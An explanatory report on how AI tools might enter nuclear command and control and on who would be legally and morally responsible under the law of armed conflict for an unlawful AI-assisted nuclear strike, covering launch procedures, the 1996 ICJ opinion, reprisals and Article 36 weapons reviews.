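# Responsibility for AI-assisted nuclear decisions under the law of armed conflict

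## How is a nuclear launch decided, and what can AI do in the process?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Some of them are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the systems that warn of an attack, plan strikes and advise leaders, or into the ordinary military systems that feed into those. If a leader orders a nuclear strike partly because of an AI system's output, and the strike turns out to be unlawful, which state has to make amends, which people could face a criminal court, and who is morally to blame? No court has tried a nuclear strike as a war crime, so the answers have to come from general rules, governments' interpretations of those rules, and scholars' arguments for extending them. The answers all depend on who does what in the decision to launch.

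### The chain from sensor to crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment through which a state learns of a nuclear threat, decides what to do and sends out the order. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) lists the five functions of NC3 in US doctrine: looking after the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, deciding, and then directing the forces. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adds that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

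The American process for deciding on a launch is the best documented. It begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket motor within about a minute of launch. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon, and track it more accurately. US Space Command manages the sensors, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, issues the warning for North America. Vice Admiral Richard Correll described this division of roles in 2025 in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He was then the nominee to lead US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which plans and conducts US nuclear operations.

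Officers then have to assess whether the signals show an attack and, if so, how large it is and where it is going. People stopped the best-known false alarms of the Cold War at this step. If the officers still consider the warning credible, the president joins a secure call with senior advisers, normally including the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the STRATCOM commander. They advise but do not vote, because only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, an arrangement Correll endorsed.

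On the call, the president picks from prepared strike options. STRATCOM and the regional commands have nominated, vetted and selected the targets long before then, and the secretary of defense has approved the plans (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*). The president may ask for an option that is not on the list, but with minutes left there is little practical chance to do so.

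The next step is authentication, in which the president reads a code from a card and officers at a military command centre check it. The code confirms only who is speaking, not whether the order is wise or lawful.

The command centre then sends a short encrypted message to the crews of the missile silos, submarines or bombers. The crews compare it with their own codes, and more than one person has to act before anything fires. No known system has a button that lets a leader ignite the rockets directly, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. A human chain of command carries the order down and is also meant to stop unauthorised launches. The crews can check that the order is genuine, but they do not see the sensor data or hear the advice behind it, and missile crews generally do not know what their missiles will hit.

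Other states assign the launch decision differently. In France it belongs to the president, and in the United Kingdom to the prime minister, who also leaves sealed letters aboard the submarines in case an attack destroys the government. Russia's doctrine gives the decision to its president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have communication briefcases, but outsiders do not know whether either could block an order. India has a written structure, which Su and colleagues describe as a Nuclear Command Authority with a political council, which alone can authorise use, and an executive council that advises it. Pakistan's National Command Authority includes civilian leaders and military chiefs. In China the decision appears to rest with the top party leadership, acting through the Central Military Commission. North Korea's 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command. Israel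 does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons.

### Minutes or days

A ballistic missile fired from a silo in Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take ten to fifteen minutes.

If an enemy missile takes half an hour to arrive, it takes several minutes to detect the launch, assess it and get the president on the line. Getting the order to the crews and launching the silo missiles before the enemy warheads land takes several more. That leaves the president, by common estimates, about six to ten minutes, or a little more, to hear the briefing and decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine, there may be almost no time.

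A leader faces this deadline only if the aim is to launch on warning, which means launching in response to sensor reports of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. The reason to do so is that silos do not move and the enemy knows where they are, so missiles that wait in them may be destroyed. Submarines at sea do not create this pressure, because they can retaliate days later. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that a state that gave up its silo-based missiles would therefore have much less to fear from a false alarm, whatever software it ran. The US military takes the opposite view. Correll told the senators that he opposed lowering the alert level of the silo missiles, arguing that their responsiveness helps to deter an attack.

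The number of states counted as ready to launch on warning depends partly on terminology. Su and colleagues report that the United States keeps the option, but that its officials tend to call it "launch under attack", meaning that several independent sensors have confirmed the attack. Su and colleagues find the term misleading because the American missiles would still leave before anything had exploded. Outside analysts apply both terms to Russia. The US government says that China may be moving toward launch on warning, citing its new silos, and Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel of China's rocket force, has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. Some analysts think India is building the capability too, despite its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Even a leader who has this capability can decide to wait.

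Neighbouring states have even less time. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That figure comes from a politician and covers only the assessment of one missile, not the decision on a nuclear reply, but it would leave no time to confer with advisers.

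Many nuclear decisions would allow time for review. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* treats a nuclear war that grows out of a conventional one as much more likely than one that starts with a surprise attack, and Shanahan notes that leaders in some scenarios would have days or weeks. A leader who is thinking about using nuclear weapons first because a conventional war is going badly has that kind of time. Staff can check the target again, lawyers can object, and someone can ask how the machine arrived at its estimate and what it was missing.

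Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, covers both urgent decisions and slower ones. Su and colleagues list the receipt of data on missile launches and how critical a threat conventional weapons pose among the matters it calls on leaders to weigh. The first would leave minutes to decide, while the second could take weeks to judge. The same leader, with the same software, could check far more in the second case.

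### Four jobs for AI

Whether nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) already uses AI depends on what counts as AI. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, traces the use of rule-based programs, which follow instructions people wrote in advance, back to the Cold War, when both superpowers partly automated their early warning, the logistics of launch orders, and missile targeting. Most of the present worry is about machine learning, in which engineers train a system on data and it picks up patterns that even they may be unable to explain.

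The public record on the newer kind of AI is thin and somewhat inconsistent. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Yet the same article quotes General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, telling senators that the command "will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate decision-making". The two statements are compatible only if "directly" is read fairly narrowly. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though work on using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack was going ahead.

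It helps to take the possible jobs one at a time.

**Classifying sensor data.** Classification software sorts sensor signals into missiles and everything else. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), US early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. In November 2026 Agahi still described its benefits as something operators would gain if it succeeded. Other ideas remain proposals, such as matching a launch's infrared signature against those of known missiles, or spotting a faulty sensor by its odd readings. China is building up a layered network of radars and satellites, but Su and colleagues say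 that AI has no direct link to that effort so far. Any estimate of how well a trained classifier would recognise a real nuclear attack is conjecture, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to train it on.

**Fusing intelligence.** Fusion means combining satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for technology that would do this for missile and space threats and find connections that human analysts might miss. The US military has already used AI for fusion in conventional war. During the 2026 war against Iran, AI helped it analyse intelligence and identify possible targets much faster.

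AI probably first influences a nuclear decision at this stage, and it could do so without anyone having chosen to use it there, because the same intelligence services and many of the same sensors serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they are given. Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI already helps with intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. She names no particular system, so outsiders cannot check how far this has gone.

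**Planning strikes and estimating their effects.** Planners have to match weapons to targets, choose routes and times, and predict what each strike will destroy. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of using AI to find the best flight path for a cruise missile, which staff can do before a conflict, with time to check the result. Saltini's survey of five nuclear powers found much interest in using AI for planning and targeting, including among Russian experts who see a use for it in planning retaliation. But much of that material concerns the armed forces in general, and interest in a system doesn't mean one has been fielded. Estimates of civilian deaths, fires and fallout matter most for the law. No state has publicly described using machine learning to produce such estimates for its nuclear options, and whether any state does so is unknown.

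**Advising on options.** The last job is to rank courses of action for a commander or a leader, or to suggest new ones. Such software is the clearest example of a decision-support system, which gives a human assessments, predictions or options but does not itself apply force. STRATCOM's leaders speak favourably of it. Correll, its current commander, has said that the nation that first makes responsible use of AI for sensing, analysis, planning and command will have "a profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Such statements show an intention, but there is no public evidence that a president or any other leader would see a machine's recommendation during a launch conference. In 2025, Shanahan thought large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were still too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions. His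 more immediate fear was that staff elsewhere in government would use them for ordinary work and that the results would end up, unlabelled, in a nuclear briefing. He wants officials to disclose any such use.

### Assistance and delegated launch

In all four jobs, a person still decides whether to launch. Delegated launch would let a machine give the order, or fire, without a human decision at the time. Several governments have pledged that humans will keep making that decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* found no serious proposal to delegate it to a machine, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to do so, now or later.

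*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) considers the possibility that automating retaliation could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order retaliation once deterrence had failed, but has less room for doubt if nobody can call it off. The Soviet Union came fairly close to automating retaliation with its Perimeter system, which could pass launch orders to the missile force if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, though, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. North Korea's 2022 law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Outsiders do not know whether a machine or officers with standing orders would carry out the strike. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated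 retaliatory launch highly risky and recommends against it.

Delegating the launch decision to AI is easy to describe but, on present evidence, unlikely. The harder cases are those in which AI assists a human decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical chain, run entirely by AI, that begins with raw sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. This counts as assistance because the leader makes the decision, but the leader's only information comes from the AI.

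### The law in outline

Two separate bodies of law apply to a nuclear strike. The law on the use of force, found mainly in the UN Charter, governs whether a state may resort to force. It forbids force against other states, and the two main exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action that the UN Security Council has authorised. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a conflict may fight. It covers the means of warfare (weapons and weapon systems) and the methods (how forces use them). It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war.

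A strike can be lawful under the rules on when a state may use force but unlawful under the law of armed conflict, or the reverse. A state under nuclear attack may defend itself, but it would break the law of armed conflict if it fired at a city to kill the people living there. If a state launches on a false warning and aims only at remote missile silos, its choice of target may be defensible, but it has used force against a country that had not attacked it. Whether an honest mistake makes a legal difference to that use of force is a separate question.

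Most of the detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. It requires attackers to verify their targets and take other precautions, and it bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Among the nuclear-armed states, Russia, China and North Korea are parties. France and the United Kingdom also joined, but with statements that the treaty's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons. The United States signed but never ratified it, and India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined. Customary rules, which grow out of the consistent practice of states that accept them as binding, apply whether or not a state has signed the treaty. American officers assume that the law of armed conflict governs nuclear planning. Correll assured the Senate Armed Services Committee that any recommendation to the president on using strategic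 forces would be consistent with that law.

If a strike breaks the rules, the state and the individuals involved are held responsible in different ways. A state is responsible for breaches attributable to it, which normally include any committed by its armed forces. It must stop the breach and make reparation, for instance by paying compensation. An individual is tried in a criminal court, where the prosecution must prove what that person did and what they knew or intended. A state may therefore owe reparation for a strike even if no individual committed a crime, and convicting a general does not settle what the state owes. Software is neither a state nor a person, and no existing court could try it. Moral blame does not exactly match either kind of legal responsibility, since an official may deserve it for carelessness that no criminal statute covers.

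The four jobs for AI raise different legal questions. A misclassified sensor signal first raises the question of whether there was any attack to defend against. Faulty data fusion can make a civilian site look like a military target, and a wrong estimate of effects can make excessive harm look acceptable. An advisory system may omit the lawful option. In a launch on warning, planners and engineers who are not on the call with the president would have finished much of this work months before the alarm.

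## When is the use of a nuclear weapon unlawful?

No treaty that binds the nuclear-armed states prohibits every use of nuclear weapons, so whether a given strike is unlawful depends mostly on the general rules of the law of armed conflict. Many of these rules are older than nuclear weapons, but the major nuclear powers have accepted that they apply. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the leading legal opinion on the subject, quotes Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as accepting that the law of armed conflict covers nuclear use. States disagree about which uses that law prohibits.

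### The rules a strike can break

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. In *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) count nuclear-armed submarines, bombers and NC3 facilities as military objectives by nature. A command post under a city therefore passes both tests. But an object is not a lawful target if the only purpose of striking it with a nuclear weapon is to send the enemy's leaders a political message, because the advantage must be military.

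An attacker with a lawful target can still break the ban on indiscriminate attacks, meaning attacks that strike military targets and civilians without distinction. An attack can be indiscriminate because it is not aimed at a specific military objective, because the weapon is too inaccurate to hit one, or because the weapon's effects will spread too far. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg's examples include firing a laser-guided nuclear weapon while knowing that cloud or smoke over the target will interfere with the guidance, and launching a strike although the forecast shows wind carrying heavy fallout over populated areas. Additional Protocol I also forbids treating several separate barracks and depots in a town as one large target.

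Arguments about nuclear strikes on genuine military targets are usually about proportionality. Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and customary law contains the same rule. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against destroyed missiles, and comparing the number of civilians killed with the number of soldiers killed does not settle whether an attack is proportionate. According to Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, the attacker must ask in good faith whether a reasonable decision-maker with the same information would go ahead.

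Planners have to count the deaths they should expect from contamination that spreads after the explosion, but not fear or stress. The military advantage may come from a larger operation that includes the strike, but the commander must be able to say what that advantage is. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg think the commander must be nearly certain that a nuclear attack will bring the advantage. They also reject the argument, often made about Hiroshima, that ending a war sooner is enough to justify an otherwise unlawful nuclear strike.

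Both sides of this comparison are forecasts, so whether a strike is excessive depends on what the attacker could reasonably have foreseen, even if more or fewer people die than expected. If an AI system estimated the casualties, its estimate would be part of what the attacker knew, but separate duties to verify targets and review weapons limit how far a state may trust it.

The law also protects combatants by forbidding weapons that make them suffer more than is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military aim. It does not limit how many enemy soldiers may die. The obvious concern with nuclear weapons is radiation, which can kill slowly or cause cancer long after the war is over, when the suffering no longer serves any military purpose.

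Additional Protocol I also prohibits means and methods of warfare that can be expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". The damage must meet all three conditions, and some negotiators took "long-term" to mean decades. Lawyers widely regard this rule as one the treaty introduced in 1977, so it does not bind states that excluded nuclear weapons from the treaty's new rules. Customary law still forbids those states from wantonly destroying the environment, and they must count expected environmental damage when they judge whether an attack is proportionate.

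Fallout also crosses borders, and neutral states have a right to be left out of the fighting. The Pacific state of Nauru argued that this right protects a neutral country from damage caused by a war elsewhere, as well as from the entry of troops. The International Court of Justice agreed that neutrality applies whatever weapon a state uses, but did not say exactly what neutrality requires. It therefore left open some states' argument that neutrality rules out any weapon whose effects cannot be kept inside the warring countries.

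### Two hypothetical strikes

Suppose a state is considering two nuclear strikes, one on a mobile missile unit in a desert and the other on a command bunker under a city. Every figure in the table is invented.

| | Missile unit in the desert | Command post in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 5 kilotons, exploding in the air | 100 kilotons, exploding at ground level to reach the bunker |
| Expected military deaths | 200 | 60 |
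| Expected civilian deaths from the explosion | 15 | 200,000 |
| Expected civilian deaths from fallout | Almost none | 50,000 |

Both targets are military objectives, so both strikes pass the first step. If the missiles are about to be fired, 15 civilian deaths would probably not be excessive, and the desert strike could be lawful. It would be much harder to defend if a conventional missile could do the same job with less harm to civilians. The legal assessment would also change if the weapon had to explode on the ground and the wind was blowing toward a town, because the planners might then expect 3,000 civilian deaths instead of 15 for the same military gain.

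The city strike is lawful only if the military advantage of destroying one bunker justifies killing a quarter of a million civilians. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg accept that heavy civilian losses can be lawful if the military advantage is great enough. A government might argue that the advantage is great enough here because the officers inside are about to order an attack that would kill a million people. That advantage exists only if destroying the bunker stops the attack, which it will not do if the enemy has a second command post or has already sent the order. Without strong evidence that it would stop the attack, the strike would be unlawful on almost any reading of "excessive".

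The British government gave examples like the desert strike to the International Court of Justice, arguing that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. The Court replied that no state had specified the exact circumstances that would justify such a strike, or whether limited use would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. It said it could not rule on the argument without this information. It is still unsettled whether planners must also count deaths from the enemy's retaliation, which could raise the toll of the desert strike from 15 to millions.

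### What the Court decided in 1996

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Fourteen judges answered on 8 July 1996 with an advisory opinion, which carries great weight but does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case. The opinion contained six findings.

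| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons. | Unanimous |
| No rule comprehensively and universally prohibits it as such. | 11–3 |
| A threat or use of nuclear weapons is unlawful if it violates the UN Charter's ban on force and fails to meet all the requirements of self-defence. | Unanimous |
| Any threat or use should also be compatible with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons. | Unanimous |
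| Threat or use would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot conclude definitively whether it would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence, with a state's very survival at stake. | 7–7, decided by the President's casting vote |
| States must negotiate in good faith to achieve nuclear disarmament, and complete the negotiations. | Unanimous |

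The judges split evenly on the finding that the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival is at stake. The court called the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict because of their effects, but said it could not conclude with certainty that every use would break that law. It also cited each state's right to survival and the long practice of nuclear deterrence.

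The judges were less divided on the general rule than the even vote suggests. They voted on the general rule and the reserved case together, so a judge who accepted one and rejected the other had to vote for or against both. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, which summarizes the opinion and the judges' individual statements, shows that the seven who voted against had quite different reasons.

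Judges Weeramantry and Koroma thought the finding too weak, because in their view every use would be unlawful. Judge Shahabuddeen thought the Court could and should have given a definite answer. Judge Oda thought it should not have taken the question, and Judge Higgins complained that it had never shown step by step how the rules led to the word "generally". Vice-President Schwebel called the general rule "not unreasonable" but strongly objected to the Court having no answer for the extreme case. Judge Guillaume wanted the Court to say openly that a state may use nuclear weapons as the last means of ensuring its survival. Adding Weeramantry and Koroma to the seven who voted in favour gives at least nine of the fourteen judges who thought that using nuclear weapons would generally or always be unlawful.

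### What the reserved case means

Guillaume took the Court's silence on the extreme case as permission, reasoning that states remain free to act as they see fit where the law gives no guidance. Judge Fleischhauer, who voted for the finding, also believed that nuclear use could be a lawful last resort, but within much stricter limits. The attack would have to threaten the state's existence, and the response would still have to meet every condition of self-defence, including proportionality.

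President Mohammed Bedjaoui, whose casting vote carried the finding, wrote that the Court's uncertainty about the law did not leave "the door ajar" to recognising nuclear use as lawful. In his view, a state fighting for its survival must still obey the basic humanitarian rules, which the Court had called "intransgressible". Judge Ranjeva added that the law of armed conflict applies equally to aggressors and victims, so self-defence cannot suspend it.

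Bedjaoui's reading fits the rest of the opinion better. The Court said elsewhere that proportionate force in self-defence must also comply with the law of armed conflict, and every judge agreed that nuclear use should meet that requirement. If a threat to a state's survival lifted the requirement, both sides in a desperate war could claim the exemption. However, this reading makes it hard to explain why the Court mentioned survival. If the Court had doubted only whether some low-yield strike could spare civilians, it would not have mattered whether the state using the weapon was close to destruction.

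The dispute is partly over whether deterrence counts as practice that can create law. Schwebel thought it did, because the permanent members of the Security Council had openly relied on nuclear weapons for about 50 years with the support of many other states. He cited the Gulf War, in which a threat that Iraq understood as nuclear may have deterred it from using chemical and biological weapons. Judge Shi disagreed, arguing that deterrence is a policy of some powerful states and their allies, a small part of the world's states, and cannot create law for the rest.

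People have stretched the opinion in both directions. *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes it as a ruling that nuclear weapons are "generally illegal". The finding was about threat and use, and the Court did not hold that merely possessing the weapons is unlawful. Colonel Charles Dunlap, a US military lawyer, argued in 1997 that a state's "survival" could include its freedom from coercion with weapons of mass destruction or from an overwhelming conventional threat. His reading would make the case the Court reserved for extreme circumstances a fairly ordinary one.

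### What the United States accepts

Dunlap's article is one of ten documents that STRATCOM released in 2019 under the Freedom of Information Act. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) publishes and summarises them. The dated documents run from 1995 to 2018, and the legal position in them hardly changes. No rule makes nuclear weapons unlawful as such, but the ordinary rules on military objectives, proportionality and unnecessary suffering apply to them in full.

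In a 1995 memorandum to senior staff, the lawyers called the idea that the law of armed conflict does not apply to nuclear operations "flatly wrong". They added that STRATCOM cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to an order from the president, since STRATCOM itself writes the options. In another memorandum, from the late 1990s, the lawyers said that legal advisers must review all operational plans and all targets chosen in advance, including nuclear ones.

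Dunlap described how planners can reduce civilian deaths by choosing a smaller or more accurate weapon, using several small weapons instead of a large one, changing the height of the explosion, or moving the aim point away from civilians. STRATCOM already had software that predicted deaths and injuries for each option. Dunlap thought the software was useful for legal review but warned against applying its results mechanically.

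In places the American position is more permissive than the wording of Additional Protocol I, which the United States never ratified. Under a memorandum from 2000, the test is whether civilian harm "clearly outweighs" the expected advantage. The memorandum also cites a standard that the military's Joint Staff proposed as a condition for ratifying the protocol. Very few strikes would fail that standard, which treats civilian losses as excessive only when they are "tantamount to the total disregard for the safety of the civilian population".

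The United States also defines targets more broadly, including objects that help an enemy sustain its war effort, which could cover the main products of its economy. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg object that nearly everything in a country supports its war effort a little, so hardly anything would remain protected. STRATCOM's own lawyers were more careful, writing in 2015 that facilities whose only military contribution is the tax they pay are normally civilian, while noting that some Pentagon handbooks disagreed. An undated briefing adds that "coercive value" is not a military advantage, so planners could not justify destroying a factory solely by the pressure this would put on the enemy's government.

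These papers are good evidence of what STRATCOM's lawyers advised but weak evidence of how planners applied the advice, because the censors removed the details needed to check this. For example, the 2000 memorandum concludes that no special legal restriction protects a certain category of target, but the category's name is blacked out.

### What Britain and France excluded

The British and French statements on Additional Protocol I do not exempt the two countries' nuclear weapons from the law of armed conflict, though they are sometimes read that way. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 1998, it said that the rules "introduced by the Protocol" apply only to conventional weapons. The duty not to attack civilians is older than the treaty, so the statement leaves it in place. France said more broadly in 2001 that the treaty's provisions concern only conventional weapons and can neither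 regulate nor prohibit nuclear use, but customary law binds France regardless of that statement.

For these two states, it matters a good deal which rules were new in 1977. The environmental rule almost certainly was. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg concede that the specific bans on weapons that cannot be aimed properly or whose effects cannot be contained were arguably new as well. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because the older, general ban already covers any attack that ends up striking civilians and military targets without distinction. They also hold that all states must take constant care to spare civilians during nuclear operations, whatever a state said when it ratified the treaty.

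Russia, China and North Korea joined Additional Protocol I without making a statement about nuclear weapons. By Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg's reasoning, the whole treaty, including the environmental rule, applies to these states' nuclear weapons, so they have stricter obligations than the three Western nuclear powers. STRATCOM's lawyers would disagree, since they wrote that the negotiators had understood from the start that the treaty's rules would not cover nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice did not decide the point. It noted that the treaty conference had held no substantive debate on nuclear weapons, and that the customary rules applied to them in any case.

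### The treaty ban and the right to life

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, contains the outright ban that the Court could not find. Its parties promise never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances, and they declare in its preamble that any use would violate the law of armed conflict. The treaty entered into force in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, but no nuclear-armed state has. The United States, the United Kingdom and France announced in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join and would not accept any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law.

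The treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, but its supporters can cite it as evidence that a customary ban is forming. In 1996 the Court saw early signs of such a ban in the General Assembly's yearly resolutions against nuclear weapons, but found that many states' reliance on deterrence was keeping it from becoming law. The nuclear powers and their allies still rely on deterrence.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids the arbitrary taking of life. The Court held that this protection continues in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in battle are arbitrary. The Covenant therefore does not separately prohibit a nuclear strike that complies with that law.

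The Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, went further in General Comment 36 (2018), saying that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and may be an international crime. The same sentence describes the weapons as indiscriminate and capable of killing on a catastrophic scale. A government could argue that this description does not fit a small weapon used in a desert, though the Committee made no such exception. General comments are influential interpretations, but they do not bind states.

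### Reprisals

A state whose cities had suffered a nuclear attack might claim a right to respond with an act that would otherwise be a crime, as a belligerent reprisal. A belligerent reprisal is an act that would normally break the law of armed conflict, but which a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking that law. States that claim this right usually accept strict conditions. The reprisal must be a last resort, be proportionate to the enemy's violation, and end when the enemy complies with the law.

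Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians. Dunlap wrote that the United States nevertheless reserves a limited right to carry out such reprisals with nuclear weapons, because it holds that the treaty does not apply to those weapons. In a 1998 statement, the United Kingdom claimed the right to respond to an enemy's deliberate attacks on British civilians by taking measures the treaty would otherwise forbid, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. France entered a similar but vaguer reservation.

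Dunlap also cites the philosopher James Child, who argued that civilians weaken their own immunity if they fail to restrain a government that commits nuclear aggression. This is hard to accept as law, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. It is also weak as a moral argument, because it would weaken the immunity of small children and people living under a dictatorship.

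Courts have not settled whether a nuclear reprisal can be lawful. The International Court of Justice said only that proportionality would govern any right of reprisal that exists. In 2000 a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the Kupreškić case, that customary law now forbids reprisals against civilians. Britain's 2004 military manual called the chamber's reasoning unconvincing and contrary to most state practice. In 1995, three years before its nuclear weapons tests, India told the International Court of Justice that a nuclear reprisal would violate humanitarian principles even if the enemy had used nuclear weapons first.

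Even if a right of reprisal exists, it would be difficult to use in a nuclear war. A reprisal must aim to make the enemy stop breaking the rules. If the enemy has already fired all its weapons, a strike cannot serve that aim and is only revenge. A state that launches on a false warning cannot call its strike a reprisal either, because the enemy had not broken any rule.

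## What must be checked before a state relies on AI in nuclear planning?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that governments discussing AI in nuclear systems concentrate on keeping a "human in the loop". But a human who receives an AI system's output during a crisis may be unable to tell whether the system works well. Someone has to check this beforehand, and two articles of Additional Protocol I are relevant to how they do so. Article 36 requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Article 57 lists the precautions that people must take when planning and carrying out an attack.

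Hardly any state denies that the law of armed conflict covers military AI, but states and scholars disagree about what the law requires. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to two, with five abstentions, to affirm that it applies at every stage of an AI system's life.

### Is the software a means or method of warfare?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international rule that binds that state. The Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method". A decision-support system that estimates how many people a nuclear warhead would kill is not obviously a weapon, so whether the state must review it depends on what "means" and "method" cover.

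Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that many such systems are means of warfare. He relies on a 2003 definition by Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces. It covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Buchan includes Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that mark people and buildings in Gaza as possible targets, because they inform targeting, even though analysts vet their suggestions and officers make the final decisions. Software that maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate would not count.

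Klonowska (2022) reaches a similar result with four criteria. Reviewers should ask whether using the system could lead to a breach of international law, whether it is integral to critical decisions such as targeting, whether it turns raw data into information a commander can act on, and whether the military intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities. She points out that many states already review cyber tools, even though these don't resemble traditional weapons.

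In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) take the opposite view. They define means of warfare as weapons plus whatever a weapon needs to work, and methods as the ways forces use them. They argue that a system that only informs a commander's decision is neither, any more than the computer an officer uses to prepare slides for a targeting meeting. They make an exception for a system that chooses targets for other units to strike without a further human decision, because automating the decision to attack is a distinct method.

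However, Sari and Evans are interpreting the phrase "means and methods of attack" in Article 57, and "means of warfare" in Article 36 may well be wider. Buchan's reading also suits the purpose of Article 36 better. Under a narrow reading, a state could hand the search for targets to software that no lawyer had to review. The weakness of Buchan's reading is that "direct impact" has no clear boundary, since good weather forecasts also make a force more effective.

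On Buchan's reading, a state would have to review a casualty estimator that helps planners choose between nuclear options. A warning classifier is a harder case because it does not choose targets. It would probably also need review under the test that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2025 in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. Under that test, states must review any decision-support system that belongs to the process in which they expect to use a weapon, and a launch on warning depends on a warning. The ICRC recommends that states never put such tools into nuclear command and control, but no existing treaty prohibits this.

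### Which nuclear-armed states have to do a review?

Russia, China and North Korea have the clearest duty to review such software under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, because they joined the treaty without excluding nuclear weapons. Britain and France can argue that Article 36 is one of the new rules they excluded from applying to nuclear weapons. But software that reaches a nuclear briefing may also serve conventional forces, and if it is a means of warfare, both states must review it for that use. That review could still leave the nuclear use unexamined. In Britain's main guidance on military AI, Sari and Evans counted almost 50 paragraphs on ethics but only three on legal matters.

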